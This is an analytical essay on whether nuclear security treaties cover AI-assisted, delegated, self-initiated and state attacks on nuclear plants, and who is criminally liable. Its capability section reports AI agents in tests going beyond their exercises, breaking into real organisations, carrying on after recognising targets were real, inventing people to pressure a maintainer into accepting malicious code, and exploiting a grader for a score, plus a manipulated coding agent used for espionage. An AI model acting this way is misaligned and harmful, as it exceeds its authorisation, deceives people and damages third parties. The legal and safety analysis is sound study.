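# Autonomous AI attacks on nuclear facilities: dedicated treaty provisions, general obligations and the lethal autonomous weapons talks

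## The question and the law it concerns

A few treaties and UN resolutions oblige states to protect civilian nuclear material and nuclear facilities, and to punish people who steal the material or sabotage the facilities. Diplomats wrote the main texts between 1979 and 2005, and none mentions artificial intelligence. For most purposes that may not matter, since a duty to guard a power plant against terrorists still applies if the terrorists use AI. The harder case is an AI system that attacks a plant without a terrorist directing it.

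In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) exclude from their analysis an "independently reasoning AI" that would attack a nuclear facility on its own initiative. They explained in a footnote, written in April 2025, that such an AI still lay in the future. They added that legal instruments might need to address this case directly, and that related topics were being discussed in the talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and in the wider debate on AI governance. LAWS are, broadly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, though states have not agreed a final definition.

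The footnote is attached to a sentence about criminal law. In the main text, the two authors argue that the offences in the 2005 treaty on nuclear terrorism are broad enough to include the use of AI to help a person commit them. That argument assumes a person commits the offence, and the footnote concerns cases where there may be no such person.

The report containing the footnote is mostly about how AI changes the risk that counterfeit or tampered parts, software and data reach a nuclear plant through its suppliers. Its publisher, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), is a non-governmental research and training organisation that the Austrian foreign ministry and an American research institute set up in 2010. The report grew out of a workshop in Vienna on 14 and 15 January 2025. According to VCDNP's *Workshop on the Nexus of Nuclear Security* (2025), 23 experts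 from regulators, industry, universities, research institutes and international organisations heard three background papers and then split into small groups. They discussed, among other topics, whether the international framework for nuclear security is flexible enough for AI. The background paper on that topic became Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025).

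Case Lackner and Nilsson have both worked within the treaty system. Nilsson ran the Office of Nuclear Security at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and verifies that states do not divert it to weapons. Case Lackner was a senior nuclear security officer there and helped run the 2022 conference of parties to the main protection treaty.

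### Theft, sabotage and the release of radioactivity

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other intentional unauthorised acts that involve nuclear or other radioactive material and the places that hold it. This wording follows the IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), the top document in the agency's guidance series. Under that document, a state may also decide that some other kind of act harms nuclear security, and should then deal with it appropriately.

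Nuclear safety, the neighbouring field, protects people and the environment from radiation whatever the cause, though in practice much of it concerns accidents. A cooling pump wearing out is a safety matter, whereas an intruder switching it off is a security matter, even if the reactor ends up in the same condition.

Nilsson recounts that early international work concentrated on the theft of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can be used to build a bomb, and that concern about sabotage and the dispersal of radioactivity came later. At a power plant, sabotage is the greater concern. Fresh fuel for most power reactors is enriched far too little for a weapon, and used fuel is so radioactive that a thief would struggle to carry it off. But the reactor core and the used fuel hold a large stock of radioactive fission products, and both go on producing heat after the reactor shuts down.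 An attacker who stops the cooling for long enough, or breaks open what contains the fuel, could spread some of that stock over the surrounding country without removing anything from the site.

Under the definitions in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), a site is a nuclear facility only if damage or interference there could release significant amounts of radiation or radioactive material. Sabotage is a deliberate act against a facility or material that could, directly or indirectly, endanger people or the environment through exposure to radiation or a release of radioactive material. A hacker who disables a plant's cooling system has probably committed sabotage even if the operators restore it in time, because the definition requires only that the act could endanger someone. Stealing the plant's payroll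 records would be a crime, but probably not sabotage under the treaty.

### The instruments

Five instruments or bodies of rules matter most here. Other treaties covering terrorist bombings, ships and offshore platforms, and the notification of neighbouring states after an accident are only marginally relevant.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1979 and at first dealt mainly with material in international transport. A 2005 Amendment, in force since May 2016, extended it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The amended Convention requires each party to maintain a system of physical protection and to criminalise theft, sabotage and related acts. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* describes the two texts as the only legally binding international undertakings on physical protection. It counted 165 parties to the Convention and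 138 to the Amendment in July 2025, so 27 parties had not accepted the extension to nuclear facilities.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention, also of 2005, is a criminal law treaty. It defines offences that "any person" may commit with radioactive material or against a nuclear facility, and requires parties to extradite or prosecute suspects found on their territory. Unlike the amended Convention, it also covers radioactive sources and military nuclear facilities. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, lists 127 parties.

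The third instrument, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), binds every UN member without requiring them to join, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. States must deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must account for, secure and physically protect related materials. The Arms Control Association explains in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* that the resolution filled a gap in international law on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The resolution is mainly about weapons, and sabotage of a power plant is at most a secondary concern.

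Unlike the binding texts, the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series is voluntary guidance. It ranges from general principles to technical manuals, including manuals on computer security. Member states approve its main documents by consensus. As of April 2025, Case Lackner and Zarka found little or no mention of AI in the series.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of weapon, belongs to a different branch of law. Its parties have discussed LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states were to discuss a non-binding text, with agreement only by consensus. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The talks concern a class of weapon, whatever its target, and are not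 specifically about nuclear power plants.

### Dedicated provisions and general obligations

Two kinds of legal rule recur in this debate, and road traffic law has both. Many countries forbid drivers to hold a mobile phone at the wheel and also require them to take due care. The phone ban names a specific technology, so drivers know exactly what to avoid and lawyers have little to argue about in court. The duty of care is general, so it covers phones, films on a dashboard screen and devices invented after the legislature passed the law, but somebody has to judge each time what due care required.

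A dedicated provision is a treaty clause that names AI or autonomous systems and sets a rule for them. It could be a single sentence in an amendment or the core of a new treaty. The nuclear security treaties contain none. A general obligation is a duty worded without reference to any technology. The standard example is Principle G of the amended Convention, under which a state should base its physical protection on its "current evaluation of the threat". If a government concludes that attackers now use AI, its protection has to take account of that, and the treaty does not need to be amended.

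A general obligation can be as binding as a dedicated provision. The negotiators of a dedicated provision decide in advance how it applies to a new technology, whereas under a general obligation each government decides for itself as the technology arrives, and governments may decide differently or not at all.

### Four attackers

Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear law arises because people have different attacks in mind. The example here is Estmere, a fictional power plant with two reactors and a pool of used fuel, forty kilometres from an international border. Its host state has joined both the amended Convention and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

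In an AI-assisted attack, people plan and carry out the attack, using AI as a tool. A group that wants to cause a release at Estmere uses a language model to write convincing emails to a maintenance contractor, forge a parts certificate and sort through thousands of photographs of the site. Members of the group choose the target, break into the network and switch off the pumps themselves. Case Lackner and Zarka mainly considered this kind of attack. They judged in early 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack and make ordinary criminals more capable.

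In a delegated attack, a person gives the order and an AI system carries it out. Someone with a grudge against the plant's operator tells an AI agent (a system that can take a series of actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions) to shut down Estmere's cooling, and takes no further part. The agent finds the contractor, picks a way in and disables the pumps. The person intended the result but may not know how the agent achieved it.

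A self-initiated attack is one that an AI system chooses and carries out without any person ordering or intending it. The category includes attacks by an AI that has turned hostile, as well as cases where an AI damages the plant while pursuing a harmless task someone gave it. Suppose an electricity trading firm asks its agent to increase profits over the winter. The agent works out that prices jump whenever Estmere goes offline, gets into the plant's network to force a shutdown, and disables the cooling in the process. Nobody at the firm had thought about Estmere. "Chooses" means only that the system's own planning, rather than a person's instruction, settled on the plant, and doesn't imply consciousness or malice.

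This attack fits badly into the division between safety and security. No human intended harm, as in an accident, but an AI agent found and exploited a weakness in the plant's defences, which security staff train to stop. The IAEA defines a nuclear security threat as "a person or group of persons with motivation, intention and capability" to commit the acts in question. Read literally, this definition excludes an agent acting alone, although a state could still treat the event as a security matter under the catch-all for other harmful acts. The definition comes from non-binding guidance, but it shows how firmly the field has assumed that attackers are human.

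A state attack is one carried out by a state's forces or agents, whether or not they use an autonomous weapon and however much the machine does by itself. The neighbouring state might send drones that pick their own targets inside Estmere's fence, or its intelligence service might release an AI agent on the plant's network. These attacks need separate treatment because both nuclear security conventions leave the activities of armed forces in armed conflict to international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

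Whether AI should have any part in the command of nuclear weapons is a different question, because it concerns how a state decides to use its own arsenal, whereas all four attackers target a civilian plant. The treaties also separate the two. The amended Convention does not apply to material for military purposes, and Article 4 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), does not address the legality of states using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

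### The main positions

Case Lackner and Zarka consider the existing framework broad and flexible enough to deal with attacks by people who use AI, but say that national threat assessments, regulations and guidance need updating. They also want nuclear security specialists to join discussions on AI governance. Nilsson notes that revision of the conventions "has been raised as an option" but leans somewhat tentatively against it, on the grounds that their principles are general enough to cover AI and that revision is slow while the technology keeps changing. VCDNP's *Expert Papers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied Nilsson's paper, is more urgent, saying that the legal framework "will need to adapt" to remain effective. Case Lackner and Zarka accept that general wording may not be enough for attacks that an AI initiates itself. The organised demand for dedicated provisions comes from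 outside the nuclear field and concerns weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted over 70 states in August 2026 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW group's text. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), reported record support for negotiating legally binding rules.

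## What AI can contribute to an attack on a nuclear facility

How urgently governments need a rule for self-initiated attacks depends on how soon such attacks could happen. In April 2025, Case Lackner and Zarka treated them as a future threat. Two groups can judge whether that is still right, and until recently they had little contact. Nuclear security specialists know what barriers an intruder would have to overcome to cause a release of radioactivity. AI companies, and the bodies that test their models, know what the models can do on a computer network. Much of the testers' evidence dates from 2026, after the specialists had published their main assessments.

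### What nuclear specialists expected

In July and October 2025, VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety, held online workshops for representatives of AI companies and international nuclear security experts. The organisers also consulted other experts individually and in groups. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reported the results in December in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They present the paper as independent research, though the Forum funded the workshops, and VCDNP listed Kara as the Forum's AI safety manager at a panel in Vienna that month.

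The participants asked how a general-purpose AI model could help someone steal enough weapon-usable material for a crude bomb, or sabotage a plant badly enough to harm people off-site. They excluded weaknesses in AI systems that the plants themselves install. They also assumed a human attacker, a limit the Frontier Model Forum states in its summary, *Research Update* (2026). Their findings therefore apply to AI-assisted attacks and, since they considered AI agents as tools, partly to delegated ones. They did not study self-initiated attacks.

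Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into target selection, planning (which includes acquiring skills) and execution. Most participants thought AI would help mainly with selection and planning, because both consist largely of gathering and interpreting information. The civilian nuclear industry discloses a lot of information in licence applications, environmental assessments and court cases. Hardly any attacker could read and understand all of it unaided, but a model might be able to, and could then help a fairly unskilled person find a weaker target. The participants expected faster and better versions of known attacks rather than new kinds.

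Some experts doubted that the newest models added much even here, because older software could already sift large amounts of data. Case Lackner and Kara did not settle the question and pointed out that the answer could change with each generation of models.

They expected AI to help less with execution. A model might write code for an intrusion or produce false data to mislead the staff, but at the highest-risk facilities an attacker would probably still need physical access. The Frontier Model Forum likewise called AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. It argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting at the material or the critical systems, which nuclear knowledge alone does not solve. AI developers can train a model to refuse certain questions about pathogens, but that approach is harder to apply here, because much of what would help an attacker at a nuclear plant would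 also help at a refinery or a waterworks.

All of this is based on expert judgment, not experiments. The Forum acknowledged that developers struggle to test their models for nuclear risks because the details of plant defences are secret. The participants knew the plants well, but when they last met online, in October 2025, they had seen little public evidence of AI carrying out a long intrusion mostly by itself.

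### Drones and robots

In April 2025, Nilsson was sceptical that a machine could give an attacker the necessary physical access, though others were already describing drones and uncrewed vehicles at nuclear sites as a "new" threat. She argued that even a small group of people would have great difficulty reaching a vital area, a part of the plant where sabotage could lead to a radioactive release. A remotely operated machine would have to pass several checkpoints and then do something useful to the attacker, and she thought the whole sequence "appears overwhelming". She recommended closely evaluating whether such a machine could defeat the barriers at all, and how long it would take.

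Nilsson's assessment concerns a machine that has to get inside the facility. Better AI could let it operate without a pilot or radio link, but it would still have to get through locked doors. A drone that watches the guards from outside, or one that carries explosives, is a different problem and may be easier for the attacker. Her assessment was an estimate made in early 2025, and she did not report any trial of a machine against real barriers.

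### Intrusions that AI mostly carries out

The evidence has changed more for attacks on computer networks. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, described a spying operation in which hackers manipulated its coding agent into breaking into other organisations' systems (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and chemical manufacturing. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing data for removal. Anthropic reported only minimal human involvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025).

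The percentage measures how much of the work the agent did. People still decided to spy, and they set the agent to work, so the roles were divided much as in a delegated attack. Anthropic also attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which makes it a state attack as well. An attack can be both, since a state can be behind an attack that an agent carries out.

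An agent that can steal files from an office server may not be able to stop a pump, because industrial machinery runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that open valves and start motors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured both abilities with simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, called Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

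In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced, on both. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but that it never completed Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this failure doesn't necessarily show the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computing.

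By May AISI had received a newer version of the same model, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the result and estimates the speed of progress. In February the institute had calculated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

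In *The AI Security Landscape*, remarks from June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's director instead described the models' abilities over the same period as the continuation of a long trend, with no unexpected jump, but accepted that they pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. This disagreement matters little to someone responsible for a nuclear plant, because new defences can take years to design, license and install, and on either view the models will have improved a great deal by then.

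AISI's simulations are easier than a real attack because the networks are small, the attacker starts with access, nobody is defending, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts under those conditions might set off an alarm on its first attempt at a real plant and not get a second. However, AISI capped the computing effort for each attempt and thought that more would have produced better results. The figures also date from spring 2026, and both companies have built stronger models since.

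Such abilities will not stay with the companies that first develop them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. AISI cautioned that its measurement did not show whether open models would match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Case Lackner and Kara had already cited open models as one reason the burden of defence would fall mostly on the nuclear side.

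### Agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen

So far people had picked the targets. In the summer of 2026 two AI companies and AISI disclosed cases in which nobody had.

In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test in which each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company meant the agents to work offline, but according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got onto the internet and shared what they found with one another. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

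The agents were, in effect, trying to cheat in an exam. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had the hidden answer but continued because they had wrongly inferred that the grader also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI described the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

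The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI published in part, makes the case harder to classify. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. One held back, but proceeded when another agent sent it a message to go ahead within six minutes. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. OpenAI's staff did not know that its own models were responsible until the company connected the two events on 20 July.

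The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did not have to force their way out, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four of the runs, the model was meant to attack a made-up company and instead attacked a real one with the same name. OpenAI reported a similar name mix-up in tests that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models.

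Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This seems fair for most of the runs, since the models mistook real computers for part of an exercise. It fits less well with the attacks on the company that shared a name with the fictional target, because in all four runs Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic noted that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

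AISI's case came to light on 28 July, during a comparison of simulated networks that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

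In this kind of attack, the attacker tampers with something that the victim will later install. Case Lackner and Zarka worried about a human attacker doing this in the nuclear supply chain. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

The testers gave the agents hacking tasks but did not intend them to hack a security company, a volunteer programmer or Hugging Face. By the definition used here, these were self-initiated attacks, because the systems chose the victims in their own planning. But they are weaker evidence than an attack like the one on Estmere, where a trading firm asks only for higher profits. An agent told to break into something departs less from its instructions when it attacks the wrong target.

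OpenAI's investigation also describes a training exercise in which the company asked an agent to recreate a piece of software, an ordinary programming task. The agent found an unknown weakness in the testing system, used it to reach the original software, and handed in a copy. It stayed within OpenAI's own computers, so there was no outside victim. But the agent had a harmless task and still broke in, because that was a quicker way to a good score. The Estmere agent comes to shut down a reactor in roughly the same way.

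The companies ran these tests on models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in public ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thought its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. These findings are good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare among paying customers of careful companies, but they offer much less reassurance about people who run downloaded models without safeguards.

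### Between an intrusion and a release

Suppose an agent gets as far into Estmere as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, so that it controls the office network, reads the staff's email and knows when the next maintenance is due. It still does not control the reactor, because the pumps run on a separate control system and the emergency shutdown equipment is separate from both. The Frontier Model Forum lists air-gapping, which means keeping critical digital controls disconnected from outside networks, among the normal defences of a nuclear facility. In many older plants, the protective equipment consists largely of relays and analogue instruments, with little or no software for an agent to attack.

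Isolation has limits, because people have to carry updates, spare parts and test equipment across the gap. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant had isolated its controls. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. It took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment. AI might reduce the preparation, but it is less clear whether it could supply the knowledge, since much of the detail about a particular plant is secret.

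An agent that reached the controls would still have to defeat several other safeguards. If the main pumps stop, the reactor shuts down automatically. Plants have further pumps to remove the remaining heat, with batteries and diesel generators to drive them. Engineers try to make the backups work on different principles so that a single fault cannot disable all of them. Staff can also operate some equipment by hand. If the fuel overheats anyway, a containment building of steel and concrete separates it from the surroundings. Several of these barriers are physical, and an agent that exists only on a network cannot break a lock or stop an operator from opening a valve by hand.

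The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 showed that diverse backups can fail together. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its generators and much of its electrical equipment. Engineers call this common cause failure, and Case Lackner and Kara include such weaknesses among the things a model might help an attacker identify. This seems the most serious way AI could contribute to an attack, because a plant's safety rests on the assumption that its layers of protection will not all fail for the same reason. Plant operators could also use AI to look for these weaknesses, and they have the advantage of working from the real drawings.

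None of the 2025 and 2026 tests or incidents described above involved a nuclear plant's safety systems, so they cannot show how well an agent could attack those systems. But the legal threshold for sabotage is well below a release of radioactive material, so an agent that disables one of Estmere's cooling systems may meet it even if the others keep the fuel cool.

### How near each attacker is

Criminals and spies already use AI in attacks, and people planning an attack on a nuclear facility would probably use it too. Experts disagree mainly about how much it would help them. The newer evidence, nearly all of which concerns computer networks, has not overturned the judgment that an attack on the most dangerous facilities still requires somebody to get inside.

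Delegated attacks are also already happening, at least for espionage. A delegated attack on a plant's office computers or its suppliers is plausible now. AISI's industrial simulation makes interference with poorly defended controls plausible too, but no one has demonstrated a delegated attack that ends in a radiological release.

States do not need AI to carry out attacks. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, Iranian-backed hackers disrupted industrial control systems in several sectors of US infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), which does not mention any use of AI in the attacks. States have also struck nuclear sites with conventional weapons. State-sponsored espionage has used AI, if Anthropic's attribution is right, and states have the money and expertise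 for the harder stages of an attack on a plant.

Evidence for the self-initiated attack has grown the most since April 2025. Agents have broken into organisations that no person had selected, though during hacking tests and mostly with reduced safeguards. An agent could therefore plausibly stray into the network of a nuclear operator or one of its suppliers, and the victim might not know for days that no human was behind it. For Estmere, this evidence makes the agent's entry into the plant's network plausible, but nobody has demonstrated that an agent could get from there to the cooling system.

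## Who is guilty when an AI carries out the attack

Suppose the trading firm's agent did get from Estmere's network to the cooling system, and investigators traced it back to the firm. To convict anyone at the firm, a prosecutor would generally need to prove a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Just Security, an American online law journal, describes these as the two essential elements of criminal liability. The nuclear conventions also oblige states to make certain acts crimes, to give their courts jurisdiction, and to prosecute or extradite suspects. All of this depends on there being a person with the required state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element.

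### The two offences

Article 7 of the amended Convention, reproduced in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), lists intentional acts that each party must punish. The relevant offence for Estmere is an act directed against a nuclear facility, or one that interferes with its operation. The offender must either intentionally cause serious harm through radiation or know that the act is likely to cause it. Serious harm means death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. Acts that the host state's law permits are exempt, so a company that lawfully tests a plant's defences by attacking them commits no offence.

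Article 2 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention applies to "any person" who "unlawfully and intentionally" uses or damages a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material or risks doing so. The person must also aim to kill or seriously injure someone, to cause substantial damage, or to force an individual, a company, an international organisation or a state to do something.

The treaty definition of sabotage is broader than either offence. It probably covers a hacker who disables one of Estmere's cooling systems but expects the backups to work. States have to protect their plants against such an attack, but the hacker may not be guilty under Article 7, because he didn't think serious harm was likely.

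The two offences also require different mental states. An extortionist who stops the pumps to obtain a ransom, sure that nobody will be hurt, could be guilty under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention because he meant to coerce the operator, but he might be innocent under the amended Convention. Knowing that people will probably die is enough for the amended Convention, whereas the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires the attacker to intend the deaths.

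Both treaties cover attempts and threats as well as completed attacks, so an attacker can still be guilty of an attempt if staff at Estmere delete the malicious software in time. They also cover people who take part in the offence, or who organise or direct others to commit it. Anyone who intentionally contributes to an offence by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose" is covered too, provided they want to further the group's criminal activity or know what the group intends.

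In a case that Ukraine brought against Russia, the International Court of Justice interpreted the words "any person" in the 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism, another UN treaty with a similar structure. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019* (2019), the term "covers individuals comprehensively", including state officials as well as private citizens. The judges were not considering machines, and their broad reading of which people the phrase covers gives no support to including software.

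The rest of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention is also written for a human suspect, who has a nationality or a habitual residence and may ask for a visit from a representative of his or her state. It is doubtful whether the offence even covers companies, since the drafters wrote "natural or legal person" for the victims of coercion but only "person" for the offender.

### Attacks that somebody ordered

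Guilt is straightforward to assign in the AI-assisted attack because the members of the group want a release of radioactivity and attack Estmere themselves. Their use of a language model matters as evidence but does not affect anyone's guilt. A member who only used the model to forge a parts certificate, knowing what the certificate was for, has contributed to the group's offence. Case Lackner and Zarka had this kind of attack in mind when they judged the offences in Article 2 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention broad enough.

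Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries genocide, war crimes and other grave international crimes, interpret the court's treaty, the Rome Statute, similarly. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) called the treaty "technology-neutral" and argued that ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to apply it to computer attacks. The office published the final policy in December 2025. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* says the final policy shows that the treaty can apply to cyber activity like any other activity.

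The draft also acknowledged that this kind of reading is limited in criminal law, where courts may not extend a law by analogy because nobody should go to prison for something the law did not prohibit at the time. General wording is therefore less adaptable in an offence than in a duty to protect a plant. A government can add AI agents acting alone to the list of threats its reactors face, but a judge cannot reinterpret the word "person" in an offence to include them.

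In the delegated attack, the man with a grudge gives one order and the AI agent does the rest. He commits the attack by setting the agent to work, much as someone who posts a bomb commits the bombing although a postman delivers it. English law calls the postman an innocent agent. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains that the law treats the planner behind such a person as the principal offender. If the intermediary is an AI system, a court does not have to ask what it knew.

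The man who gave the order should not escape guilt by arguing that the agent planned the attack itself and so broke the link between his order and the result. Courts sometimes find such a break, typically where another person has made a free and informed choice, but the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person. It also should not help him that he never learned how the agent got in.

The prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element. If the man only wanted to cost the plant's operator some money, and believed that the backups would prevent a release, he might fall outside both offences, just as he might if he had thrown the switch himself.

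Vague orders are more difficult. Somebody might tell an agent to do as much damage as possible to the country's electricity supply, and the agent might pick Estmere. The person intended substantial damage but never thought of a nuclear plant. A prosecutor could compare the order to throwing a grenade into a crowd, where the thrower need not have a particular victim in mind. The defence could answer that Article 2 requires an intentional attack on a nuclear facility. Neither treaty settles whether a general intent to damage the electricity supply is enough.

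Sometimes investigators may not have the order. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent whose user is anonymous and has unknown intentions. At Estmere, the police might find a disabled cooling system and a trail leading to a rented server. The attack could look exactly the same from the plant whether or not somebody ordered it. The best evidence would be the text of the instructions. An AI company may have kept it, but if the attacker ran a downloaded model, the only copy may be on the attacker's computer.

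### An act without an offender

The trader who set up the profit-seeking agent asked it for higher earnings over the winter. Setting up trading software is not an act directed against a nuclear facility. Even if a court accepted that he had interfered with Estmere through his agent, he would lack the mental element of both offences, because he did not intend radiological harm or know that it was likely. The rules on attempts and participation don't make him guilty either, because he neither tried to commit an offence nor joined anyone else in one.

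The agent planned the shutdown, but it is not a legal person, and making it one would not necessarily make it guilty. The shutdown was meant to raise prices, and the agent disabled the cooling in the process. A human trader who did the same would be guilty only if he knew that serious harm was likely, or had one of the aims listed in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. In a self-initiated attack of this kind, it is possible that neither the software nor the people who run it intended harm.

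The *AI Crime* project at Germany's Max Planck Institute for criminal law defines an AI crime as conduct by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human being with the necessary mental element had engaged in it. An agent that attacked Estmere in order to spread radioactivity would commit an AI crime under this definition, but the prosecutor would still have nobody to charge under the two conventions.

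The position changes if a person knowingly joins the attack. Krook focuses mainly on agents that hire people through online job platforms to do physical work. This matters for nuclear plants because an attacker probably still needs an insider at the best-protected ones. One such platform, RentAHuman, lets agents advertise tasks to people. In February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to bring a Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club.

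An agent could similarly advertise for a maintenance worker to plug a device into a cabinet at Estmere. A worker who thought this was a routine job would be innocent. If he realised what the device would do and plugged it in anyway, he would be an offender in his own right, and a prosecutor could charge him even though no human had planned the attack.

An English court has already dealt with a similar case. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. He then broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who wrote the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement for accessory liability. The court sentenced Chail but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

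### Recklessness, warnings and failures to act

Most real cases would probably involve people who had been careless to some degree. The trader's colleagues, for example, might have warned him that his agent kept breaking into other companies' systems, and he might have let it run because it was making money. He would be reckless under many legal systems, since he knew of a risk and took it without good reason. The amended Convention requires more than recklessness, and he could say, perhaps truthfully, that he had never thought about a nuclear plant or had assumed that its defences would hold. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention fits him even less, because it requires a harmful or coercive aim.

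If the agent had already disabled Estmere's cooling once, and the trader read about it and restarted the agent with the same instructions, he would be much closer to knowing what was likely to happen. Courts in several countries also treat someone who deliberately avoids finding out as though he knew. But the conventions do not define knowledge, so the verdict could depend on where he was tried.

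Developers tend to know more than a trader about what their systems do, but less about any particular attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have known since the summer of 2026 that some of their agents broke into real organisations during tests. A company that released such a model without safeguards would have reason to expect an agent to break in somewhere. But that falls far short of knowing that the agent would probably cause a radioactive release at a nuclear plant. Releasing a model is also hard to describe as an act against a nuclear facility.

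The rules about helpers do not easily apply to the developer either. If terrorists used the model, the company's staff would be guilty of contributing only if they meant to help and either knew what the group intended or shared its purpose. If nobody intended the attack, there was no group for the developer to help. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention also requires states to prohibit certain kinds of support for these crimes, but its ban on technical assistance covers only people who "knowingly" provide it.

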